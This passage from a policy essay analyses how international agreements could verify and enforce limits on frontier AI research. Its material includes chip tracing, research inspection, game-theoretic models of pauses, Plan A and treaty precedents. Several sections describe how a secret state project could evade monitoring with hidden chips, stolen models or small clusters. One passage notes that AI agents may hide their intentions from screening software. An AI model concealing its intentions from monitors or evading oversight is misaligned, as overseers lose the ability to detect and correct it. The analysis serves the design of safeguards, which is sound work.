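or about a day and a half. They draw roughly 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power at which satellites start to recognise a data centre. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice as many chips without registering them. A secret group could therefore have made half of these discoveries with equipment that the draft leaves alone.

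A group with eight chips would collect promising ideas but find it harder to learn which of them mattered. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale.

Scher would use this by reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters. If a run used a relevant method that nobody had known before the agreement, inspectors would ask where it came from. They would need a record of all the methods that existed when the agreement began, including companies' unpublished ones, to tell a forbidden discovery from an old trade secret. The check would keep new methods off the largest clusters, but a state with a large hidden cluster could avoid it. It is also uncertain how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, since published estimates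 disagree and the companies have not settled the matter.

### How many people would know

Few people can advance the frontier of AI research. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Inspectors could interview a group of that size, and many of its members know one another, so others might notice if someone suddenly disappeared into secret work. But a list of today's experts would soon be out of date. Universities train new ones every year, and much of what they need to learn is already public.

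The number of people matters most for whistleblowing. Suppose each of the $n$ members of a secret project independently has a chance $p$ of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is half a percent, a project with 1,000 members has a 99% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 members has less than a 10% chance. Real members influence one another, and a state would choose them for their loyalty, so both figures are probably too high. The difference is still a serious problem, because automation could let 20 people do the work of 1,000.

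### What automation changes

Automation should make research easier to inspect if the company cooperates. An AI agent's instructions, code and results pass through the company's computers, where software can screen them, whereas a human researcher can have an idea and tell nobody. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. The screening would have to work even when agents hide their intentions or users disguise forbidden work as something harmless.

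Automating AI research would make a secret project easier to hide. Until now, a state has needed both experts and chips, and either could expose the project. Once AI can do the research, the state needs only chips, and relatively few of them to run a finished model. Scher regards unknown data centres as the most difficult challenge for this reason. Monitoring research would then depend on finding hidden chips, which is what chip monitoring does worst.

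Scher's first line of defence is to prevent developers from building AI that can do AI research. For example, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This is harder now than it would have been a year or two ago, because models that can do part of the work already exist. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI. A state that stole one of these models and ran it on hidden chips could do research that inspectors couldn't uncover by interviewing staff. Protecting the models' parameters is therefore more urgent than most of the inspection methods, though Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

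### Where capability research ends

A domestic cap on capability research needs a rule for deciding which projects it covers, and a legislature may soon have to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* reports that California's governor is considering a special session on his AI recommendations. These include a cap on the speed of automated research, but only as a vague possibility for later.

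*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a rule like Larsen and Dean's. Restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially, it must still do so if companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply the list. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield reject that option because companies could then not use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models, which would also count, spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They accept fuzzy boundaries but would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss a dangerous one. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for a cap on compute, but Barnett's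 figures suggest that some of this work may matter a good deal.

Research that improves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was partly an attempt to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Larsen and Dean would count it entirely as capability work because it has some capability benefit. Otherwise, a company could avoid the limit by describing almost any improvement as a way to make its models more reliable. But if a safety project with some capability benefit uses up the same allowance as a pure capability project, a company under commercial pressure will probably drop the safety project first. A small separate allowance for mixed projects, with an outside body choosing them, would reduce this problem, though companies would lobby that body.

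Customer conversations are also hard to classify, because answering a question is not research but the company may later train a new model on the exchange. Larsen and Dean count the compute for such exchanges towards the capability total, even if the company paraphrases the text first. In their example, these exchanges take up 2% of an unrestrained company's compute, about a tenth of the compute it uses to serve customers. But nobody may know at the time whether a conversation will become training data. A company would have to either correct its earlier disclosures whenever it used old conversations or promise not to use any that it had not marked in advance.

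Even if the company keeps honest records, the compute figure could understate what it gains. Suppose it searches a million conversations and trains on the most instructive 1%. Only the compute used for those 10,000 conversations would obviously count, although the company needed the whole million to find them. Auditors should therefore examine how the company selects its training data as well as how much compute it reports.

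The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a narrower approach. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. They would encourage a company to shift resources elsewhere only if it crossed a threshold. This would interfere less with harmless research, but regulators would have to identify the dangerous kinds beforehand, whereas Larsen and Dean's rule also covers kinds that nobody has thought of.

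A company that breaks any of these rules by mistake loses some of its compute allowance, whereas under a criminal ban the same mistake could send a researcher to prison. Registering plans in advance would help honest researchers, who could find out whether their work is allowed before they start. But a secret project could use a detailed public list of forbidden methods to learn which ones are promising.

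### Two precedents from nuclear physics

Physicists have tried to keep dangerous research quiet before. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, asked colleagues not to publish on it. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), few colleagues would listen if Szilard gave no reason, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea. The first attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway.

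A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, went better. Journal editors in the United States sent papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay sensitive ones. This worked partly because few laboratories and journals were involved, war had begun in Europe, and physicists feared a German bomb. Physicists also kept the credit for their discoveries, because journals later printed the delayed papers with their original dates. One unpublished American result showed that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, misled by impure graphite, relied on heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much the withheld paper mattered.

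In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Withholding papers also did nothing to slow American research, and many of the physicists who withheld them went on to build the bomb. The episode is a precedent for limiting the spread of research, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers would stop their work.

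AI companies are similar in number to those laboratories, but their motives differ. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts them with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for DNA research, and notes that commercial rivals rarely hold back. A company may be willing to keep a method from its competitors but still use it as fast as it can.

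After the war the United States replaced voluntary silence with law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. Its spies helped, but Bostrom cites an estimate that without them it would have needed only another year or two. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

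Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation, and emphasises how difficult it is to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. Secrecy delayed rivals, but most never built a bomb because the material was so scarce. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but companies have already sold millions of them, and better algorithms reduce the number a project needs. A secrecy law for AI would therefore probably gain less time than the nuclear one did, unless governments also controlled the chips. Unlike Szilard, governments could explain the need for secrecy without revealing the basic danger, because it is already public.

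### The cost to liberty

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for accepting much more surveillance than any of this requires. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial ones, but a "black ball" is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or something comparably bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

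Suppose somebody discovers a way to destroy a city with household materials. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. If police stop each of them independently with probability $q$, the chance that they stop them all is

$$q^{8000}.$$

With $q = 99.9\%$ this is about 0.03%. For a 99% chance of stopping everyone, no more than about one attempt in 800,000 could succeed. Ordinary policing cannot come close to that, so Bostrom concludes that states would need "preventive policing", the ability to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare an attack.

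He illustrates it with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. At 140 dollars per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. States might have only hours or days of warning before an attack, so they would have to build the system beforehand, though they could leave it mostly switched off. Strong global governance would also be necessary, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone, and because states themselves may have reasons to use a destructive technology.

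Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority suppress unpopular opinions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

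Buterin objects in *d/acc* that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He thinks militaries are most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, yet any safety rule a government passes would by default exempt its own military and the companies close to it. This is a strong objection to domestic research restrictions, which could stop a university laboratory while a defence contractor carried on. International inspections would partly answer it, but only if they covered military sites, which states are especially reluctant to open.

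The case for watching everyone is also much weaker for frontier AI than in Bostrom's example. Building a leading model still takes a very large number of chips, so only a few companies and states could do it. Bostrom is unsure whether domestic surveillance would help with dangers from rival states, and he notes that strong state control has made some wars bloodier.

Supporters of monitoring can argue that checks need to cover only large developers, just as Buterin's emergency pause would cover only industrial hardware. Under Scher's proposals, automated reviewers would refer a case to a human only when necessary, and an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve searches. He warns that without safeguards, governments could use many of his methods for political repression, although whistleblower channels carry little of that risk.

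Privacy filters are only as trustworthy as whoever controls them. A government that can instruct an AI reviewer to look for forbidden training methods can also instruct it to look for criticism of the government. Outside auditors would need access to those instructions, and a court would have to approve any change to them.

Limiting checks to large developers will also work less well as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, then in five to six years a single eight-chip server would need about a year to train a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today. If such a model could do catastrophic harm, governments would face something close to Bostrom's example, with far more people to watch. Even people who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to consider restricting research now, since supervising tens of thousands of specialists intrudes on far fewer lives than supervising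 everyone. But governments might keep the powers and extend them anyway. A law that names the organisations it covers and expires unless the legislature renews it would make that harder.

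## Would rival states agree, and would an agreement hold?

Inspectors can check chips and research only in countries that let them in. A government will accept inspections if it expects an agreement to leave it better off than a race would, and if it believes it could detect cheating in time to respond.

### The choice each side faces

Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or continue capability research. Gan gives each outcome an invented value for each country. Each cell lists the leader's value first, then the follower's.

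| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the other side pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other side advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

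The numbers combine survival, control and cost. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4, or 2 if the countries share it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Winning alone is therefore worth

$$0.8 \times (1+4) - 0.8 = 3.2,$$

and joint restraint is worth $0.9 \times (1+2) - 0.2 = 2.5$.

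The dilemma disappears if governments think winning is dangerous enough. If one country advancing alone ran the same 40% risk as two, winning would be worth only 2.2. Each country would then prefer a joint pause to winning, but would still race if it expected the other to. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, this preference begins when the risk of advancing alone passes 34%. Above that level, an agreement only has to reassure each side that the other is pausing, while at lower risks it also has to remove the incentive to cheat.

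Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which is the reason to race for it, then racing raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy. The argument is persuasive about war, since a rival facing permanent defeat has little to lose. But a government can believe in the military advantage and still expect to control its own systems. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests that some American officials hold both beliefs.

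### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety a racing team would give up. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability $s$. The model also includes "enmity" $e$, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how a competitor compares a disaster with a rival's victory. At $e = 1$ the two are equally bad, and at $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins.

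If all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With any more safety than this, the second team could win by cutting corners and would think it worth the risk. For a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at full enmity, 50% at an enmity of 0.4, and zero at an enmity of 0.2. Reducing hostility can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead.

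Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals may cut corners if they discover that they are close in capability, but may compete less if they discover that they are far apart.

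Information about rivals' capabilities has a different effect once the rivals are trying to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, because a team in a race uses the information to decide how much safety it can drop, while a party to an agreement uses it to check the other's compliance. Governments would probably be wise to agree on limits before they open their laboratories to each other, or at least at the same time.

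The country that is behind may need the most reassurance. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Players developed less safely when they fell behind. Volunteers in a short game are weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the model.

### What Plan A would require

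The most detailed proposal for a deal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two countries make a deal in 2029, let AI capabilities grow under joint limits, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

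*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement that would not require either government to trust the other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones. They would then move nearly all of the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Both countries would be subject to a ceiling on AI capability, which they would raise together. During a later pause, very large numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment inside secured data centres.

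Companies would also have to publish their training methods, though not the parameters of their models. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained that openness would let outsiders spot unsafe practices and see which values a company trains into its models. He said it would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the strongest AI. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and all members could verify the results.

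The plan estimates that about 98.5% of chips would be traced, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A rough check gives a similar order of magnitude. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with 1.5% of a country's compute runs at about 12% of full speed, so it needs about eight years to make the progress that a full-speed project makes in one. The secret project could move faster if it stole a strong model, and it could use any published method without having to discover it.

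Chips would accumulate under the deal, so the plan places each side's new data centres where the other could seize them. In the scenario described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them. Both host countries would take on a heavy burden, and each power would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

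China might accept because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. For the same reason, Americans who put a national lead first would object. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and he cites about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the group's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that the scenario assumes the political change the policy depends on. The objection is fair, but it concerns whether the plan would be adopted, not whether it would work once adopted.

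### When cheating does not pay

Gan's agreement game tests whether two self-interested governments would keep such a deal. They agree to pause and both pay for monitoring, then each decides whether to advance secretly. If one cheats and the other finds out in time to respond, the other restarts its own programme and both end up racing, with a payoff of 1.0 each. If the other finds out too late, the cheating government gets 3.2.

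Let $m$ be the average number of findings per month that the monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance of missing the programme until it is too late is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating does not pay if

$$2.5 \ge 1.0 \times (1-e^{-mw}) + 3.2 \times e^{-mw},$$

which requires $mw \ge 0.383$. Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. In general, restraint can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from the agreement.

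The window shrinks even if both countries comply fully. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. The table shows how each change, made on its own, moves that date.

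| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Each side commits to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

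Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises the value of keeping the agreement. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a cheating state to catch up before the scheduled restart.

These dates are a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last, because they are based on invented values. The example also treats being overtaken as a defeat, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the final level of capability first. Overtaking the leader would be decisive only if the follower could use its brief lead immediately, for example to disable its rival's programme.

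The level of monitoring is also lower than most governments would accept. At the start of the pause, the cheapest level that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to deter a country that cares about average outcomes, but a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed. To reduce the chance of a miss to 10%, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings a month, which would cost three and a half times as much as either country would pay.

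The threat to restart can fail too. In Gan's broader scenario, a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather wait than answer a secret advance by racing, and its rival has no reason to fear a response. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. Gan leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder, and the possibility of repeatedly renewing the agreement, which might make it easier.

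The model is most useful for testing the structure of Plan A, which would let other countries catch up before a five-year pause. If two countries are equal, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement can hold only if a short lead does little harm. If a lead becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, Gan's formula gives month 12.4, or about month 22 if compute doubled once a year instead of every six months. Both fall well short of five years, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a stop to the growth in usable chips during the pause.

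### The cost of openness

Monitoring may not cost much. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But Gan considers only the resources needed for monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security.

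Inspections of AI projects could expose trade secrets, and a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets for cyberattacks or missiles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed ban could leak sensitive information, and they count the loss of the American lead as another drawback.

A security loss of this kind has the same effect in Gan's game as more expensive monitoring. In the basic example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and cooperation cannot start if it costs more than about 47. Harm from leaks three quarters as large as the cost of the inspections would therefore prevent an agreement. Plan A removes part of the problem by publishing research methods anyway, but the country with the best methods gives up the most. Model parameters and the layout of data centres would still need protection. Equipment that confirms compliance without revealing the underlying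 work could therefore make an agreement politically possible as well as easier to enforce.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. A 1989 American government assessment of START, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The last two were easier for missiles than they would be for AI. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance, and building many more would have taken years. A single hidden AI project could matter much more if each advance sped up the next.

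START and its successor constrained the two largest arsenals for decades, although Russia suspended the successor in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A's supporters conclude that governments should use the time an agreement provides to solve alignment instead of counting on a permanent halt.

Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could turn on its developer, whereas nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, and this difference favours agreement. He also compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly despite mutual hostility and Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. But those allies had a common enemy that had already attacked them both, and Washington and Beijing have not yet treated uncontrolled AI as one.

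The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Barrett argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out was costly. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to each other, though this would put less pressure on China as its own chips improve. The bigger difference is that industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a company has no substitute for a more capable model.

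The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but had no system of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they got detailed evidence from inside only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force, whereas Gan's example allows a few months to discover a breach and respond. An unverified promise not to build superintelligence would be closer to this treaty than to START.

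### Who would run an agreement

Proposals differ most on who could stop a violator. A common suggestion is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and can report breaches to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and the IAEA model suits them badly. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer voluntarily, and each has a veto in the Security Council.

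| Proposal | Who decides | How it would stop a violator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Member states through a governing board | Report to the Security Council | Vetoes by the leading AI powers |
| Plan A | Each government, with mutual checks | Restarted competition or destroyed chips | Few steps between complaint and collapse |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A council that needs consensus | Chip removal, sanctions and, as a last resort, attack | Either power can block a finding against itself |
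| Buterin's hardware pause | Three international bodies | Any one refuses to sign, and chips stop | One body can halt all industrial AI |

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives states no procedure for handling disputes short of destroying each other's investments. This seems to be the plan's easiest flaw to fix. START had a joint commission where the two sides discussed possible breaches privately. An AI agreement could have one too, with the power to order an inspection within days. It would need less trust than a world regulator and would probably be easier to set up.

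Britain's prime minister has called for a global pact. A pact open to every country could bring in states that make chips or host data centres, but it would restrain frontier research only if the United States and China joined. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two countries disagree about the United Nations' role and which values the rules should reflect. A US-China agreement that other countries could join later therefore looks more practical than one that includes every country from the start.

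### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Much of that work has gone into shared definitions, which negotiators would need to write a limit that both sides interpret the same way.

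Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It is unclear whether the channel is operating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention it in the remarks on Shenzhen that Reuters reported. A working channel needs an office on each side that answers at any hour, and a shared definition of an incident.

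According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

China described the meeting differently. Its state news agency, Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), emphasised Xi's call for joint work to keep AI under human control. Unlike Bessent's version, this was not limited to the military, but it was Xi's proposal, not a joint decision. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the official Chinese summary announced a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" and left out chips, and the White House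 had not yet released its own summary. In September the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua still wrote of AI.

The Shenzhen promise is worth having, because an automated system could escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. But it is weak evidence that the two countries might agree to slow down. It limits how armies use AI and leaves companies free to build more capable systems. It also doesn't require either side to give up anything that the other can measure. At the same summit Trump rejected global rules for AI, and three days earlier his government had tightened its chip controls.

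Political conditions may get worse. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but an agreement that must last ten years cannot depend on both staying in power. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted by CNA thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promised. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

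### Signs of movement

The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text with the same wording in both languages would be a modest advance on Shenzhen. It would be a larger advance if the governments named the officials who run the incident channel and both confirmed that they had used it, particularly for an incident that embarrassed the country reporting it.

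A joint trial of verification would be stronger evidence, because both sides would have to give something up to take part. Each country could let the other's inspectors test their equipment at one commercial data centre that holds no frontier models. The trial would show how much such visits reveal, which is the quantity missing from Gan's game. If both sides then extended the inspections to a frontier research site, they would be accepting some risk to their own secrets for the sake of an agreement.

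Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. An audited cap on research compute would give China a definite rule to copy. Agreement would look much more likely if China responded with inspections of its own, but if it used the American pause to buy chips and speed up, that would be good evidence for those who want the United States to keep a lead.

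Several developments would make an agreement less likely to be reached or to hold. Either government might move its strongest AI research into classified military programmes, where it would be least willing to admit inspectors, or let the trade truce lapse and respond to chip controls with new limits on minerals. A narrower gap between the two countries could also hurt, because it would make China less interested in an enforced tie and, on Gan's model, leave both sides less time to respond to a secret advance.
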